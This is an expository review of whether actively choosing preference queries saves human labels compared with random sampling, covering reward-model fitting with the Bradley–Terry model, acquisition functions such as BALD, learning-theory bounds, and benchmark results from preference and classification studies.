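# Does Active Query Selection Beat Random Sampling? The Evidence from Preference Learning

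## What active query selection is and how it is compared with random sampling

Active query selection is a machine learning technique in which a system chooses which questions to ask people, aiming to learn their preferences from fewer answers. It is a branch of active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people will label. A question, or query, nearly always shows a person two things, such as two short videos of a simulated robot or two chatbot answers, and asks which is better. The answer is the label. A program uses the labels to fit a reward model, which gives any behaviour or text a numerical score. Developers then train a policy, meaning the robot's controller or the language model itself, to produce things that score highly. Selection methods are usually compared with random sampling, which draws queries uniformly at random from the same candidates. Random sampling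 takes almost no computation and needs no tuning, so a selection method is worth using only if it performs better.

Using fewer labels saves human time, though the time per label varies widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per query, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Text takes longer to compare. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models for language-model output, labelling a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and fewer than 20 annotators worked on the labels over about nine months. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people judge every sample independently and justify their choice in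 a sentence or two. It also required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, divided an earlier project's crowdworker bill by its number of samples and estimated that commissioning one human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55. A sample that one language model writes and another judges cost them one or two cents. At those prices, avoiding a third of 10,000 labels saves about $4,300 with human annotators and about $34 with the cheaper kind of AI-judged sample, before subtracting the cost of computing the selection. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further, because 5,000 of their labels came to about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing.

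### The selection loop

A selection method starts with a small set of labels, typically on random queries, and fits a reward model to them. It then scores a set of candidate queries using a rule called the acquisition function, and asks a person to answer the highest-scoring ones. The program adds the answers to the labels and refits the reward model, which changes the scores for the next round. The loop ends when the experimenters have used up the label budget, which is the number of answers they can pay for.

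Christiano and colleagues' system is an example of this loop. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces new clips. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show to a contractor. Three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the labels so far, predict which clip in each pair the contractor will prefer, and the system sends the contractor the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on the average of the three models' rewards. The team called its rule for selecting pairs a "crude approximation" and reported that on some tasks it gave worse results than random selection.

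### From rewards to answers

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how a person's answer depends on the underlying reward. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two items, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

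The number β is the rationality parameter. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1. The person picks A 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1, and over 99% with β = 5. Robotics researchers call a person who answers this way Boltzmann-rational. Many papers on language models leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe work that gives each annotator a separate β as a measure of reliability. They also point out that the answers depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every reward.

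Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the collected answers most probable under this formula. People may not answer as the formula predicts. Christiano and colleagues added to it a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

The formula allows for two kinds of uncertainty about an answer, and most of the dispute over selection methods is about how to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The reward model has seen too few labels to place A above or below B, and more labels would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves. If A and B are equally good, the answer stays a coin flip however many labels anyone collects. Aleatoric uncertainty is common in text, where labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Deep Bayesian Active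 Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). This noise limits how many labels any selection rule can save.

### Acquisition functions

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the query whose answer the reward model finds hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first item, the score is the entropy of the answer, in bits:

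H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list two variants, one based on the margin between the two most likely answers and the other on the probability of the most likely answer. With only two possible answers, all three measures rank queries identically because each depends only on how far p is from 0.5.

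Uncertainty sampling cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For that, a method needs some picture of which reward functions remain plausible given the answers so far (the posterior distribution, in Bayesian terms). The common makeshift is an ensemble, several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starts or different resamples. Write p₁ to p_K for the predictions of the K members and p̄ for their average. Ensemble disagreement scores a query by the variance of the predictions:

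V = (1/K) · Σ (p_k − p̄)²

Information gain scores it by how much the answer should narrow down the reward model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the form that most later work uses, under the name BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). The direct definition is the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters once the answer comes in, and computing it means refitting the model for every candidate and every possible answer. That quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric, so Houlsby and colleagues could compute it from the entropy of the answer instead, which takes a single fit. With an ensemble it becomes

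I = H(p̄) − (1/K) · Σ H(p_k)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if one knew which member was right.

A small example shows the difference. Take an ensemble of four and two candidate pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
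| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the two pairs equally. Ensemble disagreement and information gain both rank B higher, and Bayes' rule shows why they should. If the four members are equally likely reward functions, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If the person prefers the first item in pair B, the two members that predicted 0.9 rise to a probability of 0.45 each and the other two drop to 0.05 each, which leaves 1.47 bits. The opposite answer swaps these probabilities and leaves the same uncertainty. For pair A, either answer leaves all four probabilities unchanged.

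Variance and information gain usually rank pairs similarly but can disagree. An ensemble split evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 has a variance of 0.040 and an information gain of 0.12 bits. One split evenly between 0.01 and 0.35 has a lower variance (0.029) but a higher gain (0.17 bits), because an answer to which half the ensemble gives a 1% chance is very informative if it occurs. Both scores also depend on the ensemble being a fair sample of the plausible reward functions. If four networks all output 0.5, both scores are zero, whether the pair is a toss-up or the networks have not learned about it.

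Thompson sampling instead concentrates queries on responses that might be the best. It draws one reward function at random from the posterior and picks the response that this function ranks highest. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) offers two ways to choose the second response for the comparison. One draws it from the strong candidates with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is a candidate's predicted win score and T is a temperature that controls how often weaker candidates are chosen. The other takes the response whose chance of winning has the highest variance. Thompson sampling suits a developer who wants a good policy and does not much care how accurately the reward model ranks bad responses.

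Diversity selection deals with a problem of scale. Labelling for language models happens in large batches, with many people working in parallel and no refit between one query and the next, so a rule that scores queries one at a time can fill a batch with near-copies of a single informative query. Melo and colleagues add a second term to the information gain:

score = I + λ · [log D − ψ(n + 1)/d]

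Here D measures how far a prompt lies from its nearest neighbours in the language model's internal representation, n is the number of prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood, d is the dimension of the representation, ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Isolated prompts score higher, and each pick lowers the score of its neighbours. In the experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, while the combined score produced batches with no repeated prompts for almost the whole run.

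Optimal design, a method from statistics, leads to a similar approach. Liu and colleagues describe it for reward models that are linear in some features of the text. Each query adds an information matrix proportional to p(1 − p), which is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99, and the designer picks the batch that maximises the determinant of the summed matrices. A query that repeats information from earlier ones adds little to the determinant, so this criterion produces some diversity by itself.

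### Reading a learning curve

Experimenters compare selection methods by plotting performance against the number of labels, with one curve for the active method and one for random sampling. The gap between the curves has two readings. Measured vertically, it is the gain in performance at a fixed label budget. Measured horizontally, it is the label saving, the share of labels that the active method spares in reaching the same performance:

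label saving = 1 − (labels the active method needs) / (labels random sampling needs)

The following numbers are invented. They give a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Labels | Random sampling | Active method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 1,600 | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| 5,000 | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| 8,000 | 79.5% | 79.8% |

At 1,000 labels the active method is 3 points ahead. Random sampling needs 1,600 labels to reach the same 73%, so the active method saves 37.5% of the labels. At 5,000 labels the lead is only half a point, but random sampling needs 8,000 labels to close it, so the saving is again 37.5%. Where the curves flatten, a small lead in performance can therefore mean a large label saving, but that saving is less reliable. If runs with different random starting points (seeds) differ by half a point, the lead at 5,000 labels may be due to chance, and so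 may the saving.

Melo and colleagues report that their active selection method needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same performance on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, averaged over five seeds. They measured performance by the probability that the reward model assigned to held-out human answers. They did not train a policy, so the figures concern only the reward model.

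### Pools, generated queries and what "random" means

Some methods choose queries from a fixed pool of candidate pairs that exists before selection starts. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) scores pairs of recorded behaviour by ensemble disagreement or information gain and never runs the robot to collect more. If people have already labelled the whole pool, experimenters can reveal the labels in batches and test a method on real human judgments without hiring anyone. Other methods generate new queries, either by synthesising a pair that should be informative or, as Christiano and colleagues did, by taking fresh clips from the policy as it trains and choosing among those.

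Random sampling means different things in different papers. In Christiano and colleagues' study, the random arm draws uniformly from the current policy's clips. Both arms benefit from new clips, so the comparison tests only the selection rule. The baseline in *EnQuery* (2024), a study of robot navigation, also samples clips uniformly, but from a separate policy, while the active method takes its clips from an ensemble of policies. That comparison cannot show whether a gap between the arms comes from the choice of queries or from the available clips.

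A stricter design varies only how queries are selected. *RENEW* (2026), which learns a simulator of an environment from preferences, gave its baseline without active selection the same number of labels at each training step and the same total budget of 10,000 labels, over five seeds. The two methods performed about equally on a maze task. In one setting the baseline's error was 0.022 and RENEW's was 0.021; in another the baseline's was 0.035 and RENEW's was 0.041. The confidence intervals overlapped in both settings.

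The size of the pool also matters, since a method choosing 15 queries from 100 has far fewer options than one choosing from thousands. In an experiment in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 queries about a simulated maze, and each selection method used 15 of them for training. Random choice did slightly better than ensemble disagreement on the individual pools, but slightly worse when the experimenters merged the answers into one pool of 600. They attributed the reversal to pool size, which is consistent with disagreement's steady lead on the original, far larger pool. With such small differences and only six people, the human data are weak evidence on their own.

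## What theory predicts about savings in labels

In theory, how many labels active selection saves over random sampling depends heavily on the kind of errors people make in their answers. Active selection can need exponentially fewer labels when answers are perfectly reliable, but the saving can shrink to a constant factor, sometimes a small one, when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Finding one number

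Suppose a delivery robot can take a short path over rough ground or a longer, smooth path. A person prefers the smooth path until the detour exceeds some length t, which lies between 0 and 1,000 metres. In each query, the person compares the rough path with a smooth one of a chosen length. The developers want to find t to within 10 metres, or 1% of the range.

If the person never makes a mistake, the gap between the longest accepted detour and the shortest rejected one is about 2/n of the range after n random queries, so getting within 1% takes on the order of 100 labels. Binary search asks about 500 metres first, then 250 or 750, and halves the remaining range each time, so seven answers narrow 1,000 metres to about 8. According to the thesis *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε in this problem. Binary search needs about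 log₂(1/ε).

The exponential saving depends on every answer ruling out half of what remains. Suppose the robot's wheels rattle only within one unknown band of speeds, 1% of the range wide, and the person dislikes only the rattle. Every query outside the band gets the same answer, which gives no hint of where the band lies. An active learner then needs up to 100 queries to find it, much like random sampling.

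*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures the difference with the star number, s. It is the size of the largest set of queries for which, starting from some rule in the class, you can change the answer to any one query and no others by switching to another rule in the class. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for bands of any width. Ignoring logarithmic factors, active learning clearly beats random sampling when s is far below d/ε, where d measures the flexibility of the class and equals 1 for thresholds.

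### When answers are noisy

If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of the detour, each answer carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits. Picking out one of 100 positions takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so it requires at least about 13 answers. A program can come fairly close to this by keeping a probability for every position, updating it after each answer, and asking next about the point that splits the probability in half. Active selection therefore keeps its large advantage over random sampling. In the 2014 analysis, an error rate of up to b changes the condition to s far below (1 − 2b)·d/ε, which is met here because s is 2 and (1 − 2b)·d/ε is 80.

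Preferences are harder because their noise varies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers approach a coin toss as the two options get closer in reward, and binary search increasingly queries close options. If every 100 metres of detour lowers the reward by one unit, the person's choice is 95% predictable 300 metres from t but only 52.5% predictable 10 metres from it, where an answer carries about 0.002 bits of information.

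A program that knows the Bradley–Terry formula and this loss of reward per metre learns most by asking at t itself, since the information an answer gives about t is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest there. It still needs 400 answers to reduce the standard error to 10 metres. Random queries need only about 1,000, because the program can use the formula to learn something from queries a few hundred metres from t. If a unit of reward corresponds to 250 metres instead, answers are noisier over the whole range and the disadvantage of random queries is smaller.

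| How the person answers | Random sampling | Chosen queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never wrong | order of 100 | 7 |
| Wrong 10% of the time everywhere | order of 100 | at least 13 |
| Bradley–Terry, 100 m per unit of reward | about 1,000 | at least 400 |
| Bradley–Terry, 250 m per unit of reward | about 3,300 | at least 2,500 |

The last two rows are for t in the middle of the range and exclude the labels spent on finding roughly where it is. They correspond to label savings of at most about 60% and 24%, and requiring more precision does not raise either figure.

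The advantage is larger if the program doesn't know the shape of the noise. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* derives the best possible rates for learning a threshold under different assumptions about how quickly answers become random near it. When the answer probability crosses 50% in a straight line, as it does under Bradley–Terry, the error in t shrinks as 1/√n for the best active method and as 1/n^(1/3) for the best method using random queries. Ten times the precision then takes 100 times as many labels with active selection and 1,000 times as many with random sampling. The saving is polynomial here and becomes exponential only if the probability jumps at t. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* had already proved that active learning beats passive learning even when answers at the threshold are coin tosses.

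*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) points out that the learner had to know certain parameters of the noise in advance to achieve these gains. Later algorithms for the one-dimensional case adapt to unknown noise.

### When no rule in the class fits

The calculations so far assume that some setting of the model describes the person correctly. Agnostic active learning drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best rule in a fixed class. Let ν be that rule's error rate and ε the extra error the learner may add. When ν is well above ε, random sampling needs on the order of ν/ε² labels. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that for some patterns of noise, any active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Without further assumptions about the noise, active learning cannot guarantee a saving of more than a factor of about 1/ν.

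For text, the guaranteed saving in labels from active selection is modest. If two labellers agree 60% to 75% of the time, even a model that always predicts the more likely answer will be wrong on at least 15% to 28% of answers. This limits the guaranteed saving to a factor of roughly four to seven, ignoring constants.

For a long time theorists could not show that every problem gets even this much, because their bounds also contained Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ. It is defined using all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of queries. The coefficient is the share of queries on which at least one of these rules differs from the best, divided by r, at the value of r that makes this ratio largest. For the detours, thresholds within r of t together disagree with it over a stretch 2r wide, so θ is 2. For the rattling wheels, a narrow band could lie anywhere, so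 the rules together disagree with the best one over the whole range, and θ grows like 1/r as r shrinks.

*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) bounds the number of labels an active learner requests. The main term is a share of the incoming examples roughly proportional to θν, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and ν is the error rate of the best classifier in the class. With θ = 2 and ν = 0.2, the learner would label about 40% of the examples, and with θ = 5 the bound guarantees no saving. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the main term. By this result, the main term for the best active method is smaller than the one for random sampling in every class, by a factor proportional to ν. But the main term dominates at high accuracy, and at small label budgets the other terms can matter more.

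*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) instead guarantees that its algorithm uses at most about log|H| times as many queries as the best possible algorithm for the same problem, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. For a million rules, log|H| is about 14, so the algorithm could need more labels than random sampling and still meet the guarantee.

### Ranking items with few features

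Robot rewards usually depend on several numbers. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies n items at known positions in a d-dimensional space, where a person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point in that space. Rewards that are weighted sums of d features fit the same framework.

If items have known positions in d-dimensional space and a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point, only about n^(2d) rankings of n items are possible, so identifying the right one takes at least about 2d·log₂ n yes-or-no answers. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those before it, but asks the person only when earlier answers don't settle the comparison. Each answer narrows the region where the ideal point can lie, and after k items have been ranked, the chance that a new comparison is still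 unsettled falls as 1/k². On average the algorithm needs on the order of d·log n answers. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, it never used more than twice the theoretical minimum.

Random sampling is very inefficient for recovering an exact ranking. With 100 items in two dimensions, there are 4,950 possible comparisons, and the theorem implies that a random sample must include about 3,500 of them to have an even chance of determining the ranking. The theoretical minimum is about 24, but much of this gap comes from requiring the exact ranking. If 1% of pairs may be in the wrong order, standard bounds for noise-free learning imply that random sampling needs on the order of d/ε comparisons, or 2/0.01 = 200. Active selection still needs far fewer comparisons than that, though the difference is less than a factor of 100.

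When each answer is wrong with probability p and the algorithm can collect independent repeats, the number of queries grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² and a further logarithm. The first factor is 1.6 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.45. If one person gives all the answers and repeats the same mistakes every time, exact recovery is impossible. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of the algorithm designed for such persistent errors on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals sound. With a two-dimensional map of the signals, it used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of pairs wrong, against 23% for the map itself, which used all the data. They did not run random sampling on these judgments, so the test gives little evidence of how many labels active selection saves in practice.

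The bound on the number of answers is lower for rewards with few features, because it grows with d and hardly at all with the number of items. The benefit disappears when there are no more than d + 1 items, because every ranking is then possible. For example, the language model LLaMA 7B represents a text by 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues, so a reward that can weight all of them freely could put 4,000 texts in any order.

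### A design built for preferences

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a pool of answer pairs, each described by a feature vector z. The reward difference within a pair is z·θ*, where the weights θ* are unknown, and the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The goal is to correctly predict the preferred answer in every pair, with high probability.

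Earlier methods borrowed general criteria from optimal design. D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimal design shrinks the widest confidence interval for any pair's reward difference. Zhao and Jun argue that the width alone is the wrong target. If a wide interval lies entirely above zero, the preferred answer is already clear, while a narrow one that straddles zero still needs labels. Their design spreads the labels over the pool, with shares λ, so as to minimise

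max over pairs z of √(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |z·θ*|

Here H(λ) is the information matrix that the labels produce. The numerator is proportional to the width of the interval, and the denominator is the distance from a tie.

Because θ* is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it from a warm-up batch. In each round, it then computes the design from the current estimate, collects labels, drops the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly nonzero, and halves its tolerance. The main term in the number of labels is ρ*, the square of the minimum above. Earlier guarantees for this setting covered only the worst case, whereas ρ* depends on the actual pool and preferences.

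Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with the same reliability needs at least 8κρ* labels, up to a logarithmic factor, where κ is p(1 − p) at the largest reward difference in the pool. If that difference is 5, 8κ is about 0.05, so the main terms of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 19, ignoring other constants.

The guarantee describes how the number of labels grows but doesn't show how many to collect in practice. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, the warm-up formula gives more than three million labels. In a simulation of that size, Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels instead.

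Their second algorithm is much simpler. It always queries the pair with the largest value of

interval width − |estimated reward difference|

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to its edge. In one constructed example, d pairs each depend on a separate feature. All the reward differences are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The G-optimal rule spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops asking about settled pairs and needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random sampling also spreads its queries evenly, so it should do about as badly as the G-optimal rule.

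The greedy rule uses most of its labels on the one pair where a mistake would lose the least reward. This makes sense if the goal is to get every pair right, but less sense for training a policy, where confusing two almost equally good answers does little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the trained language model.

They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's recorded human choices between chatbot answers, training only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Across 50 runs, reward models trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with random sampling or four other selection methods. The reward models then picked the best of eight new answers. The greedy rule's picks also did better when judged by two larger reward models, but some confidence intervals included zero.

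### Rules that chase the wrong uncertainty

The best active method can never need more labels than random sampling, since it can choose at random, but a particular rule can do far worse. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed an algorithm that favours answers whose reward is uncertain but might be high. In their example, one possible answer has reward 1 and two have reward 0. The algorithm has at least a 16% chance of missing the good answer at the start. If it does, its estimates of how the bad answers compare with the good one remain uncertain, so it keeps sampling the bad ones and comparing them with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty.

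This can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r/τ, where r is the largest reward the model allows and τ is the penalty for moving away from the original language model. At r/τ = 20, that number is over 200 million. Drawing two of the three answers at random would include the good one in two thirds of the queries. To fix the problem, Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and their guarantee for this method avoids the exponential growth.

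### Assumptions that neural networks break

Nearly all the favourable results assume that the true reward belongs to the class the learner is fitting. Agnostic bounds don't need this assumption, but they compare the learner with the best rule in a fixed class, and that rule may be poor. For a large network, the class is so flexible that bounds growing with its size usually require more labels than any realistic budget allows.

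Several results also depend on assumptions about the noise. Zhao and Jun's first algorithm must know in advance how one-sided the answers to the most predictable pair are, though their greedy rule does not. Both rely on the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. These algorithms also repeat queries and assume that the answers are independent, but one person asked the same question 50 times will not give independent answers.

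The theorems also assume exact inference. Binary search and Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm can determine exactly which possibilities remain after each answer. With a linear model, a program can at least compute a confidence interval. But the intervals Zhao and Jun use hold only for queries chosen without looking at earlier answers, so their first algorithm collects a second set of labels for all the queries it has chosen before fitting the final model. A deep reward model has no comparable interval, so developers use a small ensemble or treat the network as linear near its current parameters. Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such local approximations "has not been fully studied".

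Zhao and Jun avoid part of the problem by freezing the language model, which keeps each pair's features fixed. Fine-tuning the whole network changes the features with every update, so a pair that seemed settled under the design can become uncertain again.

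## Benchmarks of active learning in supervised machine learning

Researchers have compared active selection with random sampling far more often in classification, where a label names an example's class, such as the animal in a photograph, than in preference learning. Experimenters usually take data sets that are already labeled and reveal the labels in batches, so they can test many methods on dozens of data sets and repeat every run.

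Most of these benchmarks include margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the examples with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Core-set selection does not use those probabilities and picks examples whose internal representations in the network are far from those of all labelled examples. BADGE combines the two ideas by favouring examples that would change the network's last layer a lot and in different directions.

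### Small images and better training

In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested whether the gains in earlier papers persisted with better training methods. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The large-budget runs began with 5,000 random labels and added 2,500 in each of six rounds. The small-budget runs added 250 labels at a time up to 2,000 on CIFAR-10, and 500 at a time up to 4,000 on CIFAR-100. Besides random sampling, they tested entropy, disagreement among five networks, core-set selection, and learning loss, which trains an extra module to predict the network's error on each image.

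In the large-budget runs on CIFAR-10, all the active methods clearly beat random sampling when the network trained on unaltered images. Learning loss did best, with a lead of 3.2%. Mittal and colleagues then added data augmentation, training on cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of the images. Accuracy rose sharply for every method, and the active methods finished within 0.4% of each other. On CIFAR-100, learning loss led random sampling by 1.4% without augmentation. With augmentation, the differences between methods became insignificant, and some active methods did worse than random sampling.

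Semi-supervised learning made a much bigger difference. It also trains on the unlabelled images, by pushing the network to give the same prediction for altered copies of one image. With labels for 5,000 randomly selected images, it nearly matched active methods that used 20,000 chosen labels and no semi-supervised training. Combining semi-supervised and active learning added at most 0.7% on CIFAR-10, and the combination that did so struggled to match random sampling on CIFAR-100.

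At small budgets, no active method consistently beat random sampling on either data set. The five-network ensemble was slightly ahead without semi-supervised training, but with such training random sampling did best and some active methods did considerably worse.

Mittal and colleagues expected active selection to be more useful where labeling takes more work, so they also tried semantic segmentation, in which annotators outline every object in an image. They estimated that each image takes about 33 clicks to label and allowed 5,000 clicks per round. After five rounds, entropy sampling scored about 1.1 points higher than random sampling on the standard overlap measure. Semi-supervised training raised random sampling's score by 4.1 points, and no active method improved on that result.

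They suspected, but did not test, that active selection skews the labelled set away from the test data, and that this does more harm than the informative examples do good. The evidence is also thin in places, with three runs per method (two for ensembles) and one small network for the main classification experiments. But the comparison with semi-supervised learning does not depend on small differences, since the gap in labels is fourfold.

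### ImageNet and class balance

Emam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale*, used a data set of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They first pretrained their networks with self-supervision, which learns a useful representation from the images without labels. They then tried two ways of training on the chosen labels, fine-tuning the whole network and training only the last layer with the rest frozen. Zhao and Jun used the second method for their reward models.

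When Emam and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, three methods clearly beat random sampling, including margin sampling and a version of BADGE adapted to large data sets. When they trained only the last layer, just one established method beat it, and only slightly.

One reason was class imbalance. ImageNet's classes differ widely, and the active methods selected images from some classes far more often than others. After one round, the method that selects the images with the least confident predictions had collected almost 12 times as many labels for its most common class as for its rarest. It was also the worst-performing method with the frozen network.

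To measure the effect of class balance alone, Emam and colleagues built a baseline that picks randomly but takes equal numbers from every class. It needs the labels to choose examples, so it could not serve as a real query method. With the frozen network, it beat ordinary random sampling by about 6 points in every round. With full fine-tuning, it did not beat random sampling, so imbalance cannot explain every difference between methods.

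The paper's own method, BASE (Balanced Selection), approximates this balance without the labels. For each class, it measures how far every unlabelled image lies from the class boundary. This distance is the smallest change to the image's representation that would move it into the class, or out of the class if the network currently assigns it there. BASE then picks the same number of nearest images for each class, so a budget of 10,000 labels across 1,000 classes gives ten per class. Because the network's last layer is linear, each distance is a simple projection, and the method is about as fast as margin sampling.

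BASE beat even the cheating baseline when the network was frozen, and it tied with the best methods under full fine-tuning. Emam and colleagues also ran BASE on a stronger pretrained network, EsViT, again training only the last layer.

| Labels | Random sampling | BASE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 million | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 million | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| 0.7 million | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.9 million | 80.7% | 81.2% |
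| 1.1 million | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| All | 81.2% | 81.2% |

BASE never leads random sampling by more than 0.6 points, but it saves many labels, reaching 80.5% with 29% fewer labels and 81.0% with 36% fewer. These savings depend on differences of a few tenths of a point, and the published figures have no error bars.

Preference data have no classes in this sense, because swapping the two items in a pair swaps the answer. A selection method could still select mostly one kind of prompt, such as coding questions. The near-duplicate prompts that Melo and colleagues found in BALD's batches are a mild case of this.

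### Tables and the model that chooses

The most favourable evidence for uncertainty sampling comes from tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. In *Is margin all you need?*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 69 tabular data sets and repeated each experiment 20 times. Their small setting began with 30 labels and added 10 per round, the medium one began with 100 and added 50, and the large one began with 300 and added 200.

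In the medium setting without pretraining, margin sampling significantly outperformed random sampling on 38 data sets after three rounds. In the small setting, it did so on 26 data sets after seven rounds. The differences on the remaining data sets were not significant. The average gains were modest, at 1–3% in the medium setting and 1–4% in the small one. No other method beat margin sampling by a notable amount.

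BALD, the information-gain method, did worse than random sampling. Bahri and colleagues estimated uncertainty for BALD by running one network 25 times with random units switched off, which takes less computation than using an ensemble. Adding random noise to the BALD scores improved the results, and they think this is because the noisy version behaves more like random sampling.

Active learning's advantage over random sampling depends on which model chooses the examples to label. *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) compared 17 strategies on 26 two-class data sets. The study trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between classes, and scored each strategy by its average accuracy over the learning curve. It repeated the experiment 100 times on small data sets and 10 times on large ones.

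When the support vector machine also chose the examples, uncertainty sampling had the highest average on 18 of the 26 data sets. An earlier benchmark had rated another strategy higher. Lu and colleagues traced the disagreement to that benchmark's use of logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, to choose examples for the support vector machine. Points near the straight boundary can lie far from the support vector machine's curved one, so their labels may do little to show where the curve should go. On a data set called Banana, this setup scored 80.5, against 89.3 for random sampling. When Lu and colleagues tried other combinations of models, matching the model that chose the examples to the model trained on them was better on 22 data sets.

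Even with matched models, the benefit was often tiny. On the 18 data sets where uncertainty sampling came first, its lead over random sampling ranged from 0.02 to 3 points. The scoring makes the leads look smaller because every run labelled the entire pool, at which point all strategies had the same data. Ten of the 17 strategies showed no significant advantage over random sampling.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal choice of examples could do, using a search that checks its choices against the test set. On a heart disease data set, this search scored 89.3, the best real strategy 81.6, and random sampling 80.5. The search is not a fair target because no real method can use the test set, but it shows that the order of labelling can matter a great deal and that existing strategies find only a small part of the possible gain.

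### Reusing the labels with another model

Labeled data tends to stay in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when one model selects the examples and a different model trains on them. They used four text classification data sets and three models (a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network). The active methods were uncertainty sampling, BALD and disagreement among a committee of ten models. They averaged each result over ten runs.

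When the same model was used to select examples and then trained on them, active selection beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance. At least one active method beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, data set and training set size, but nobody can know in advance which method will. When a different model was trained on the selected examples, active selection beat random sampling in only 37.5% of cases. For example, with 20% of a set of movie reviews labelled, one neural network reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on randomly selected reviews, 67.0% on reviews selected using the network itself, and 65.1% on reviews selected using a support vector machine.

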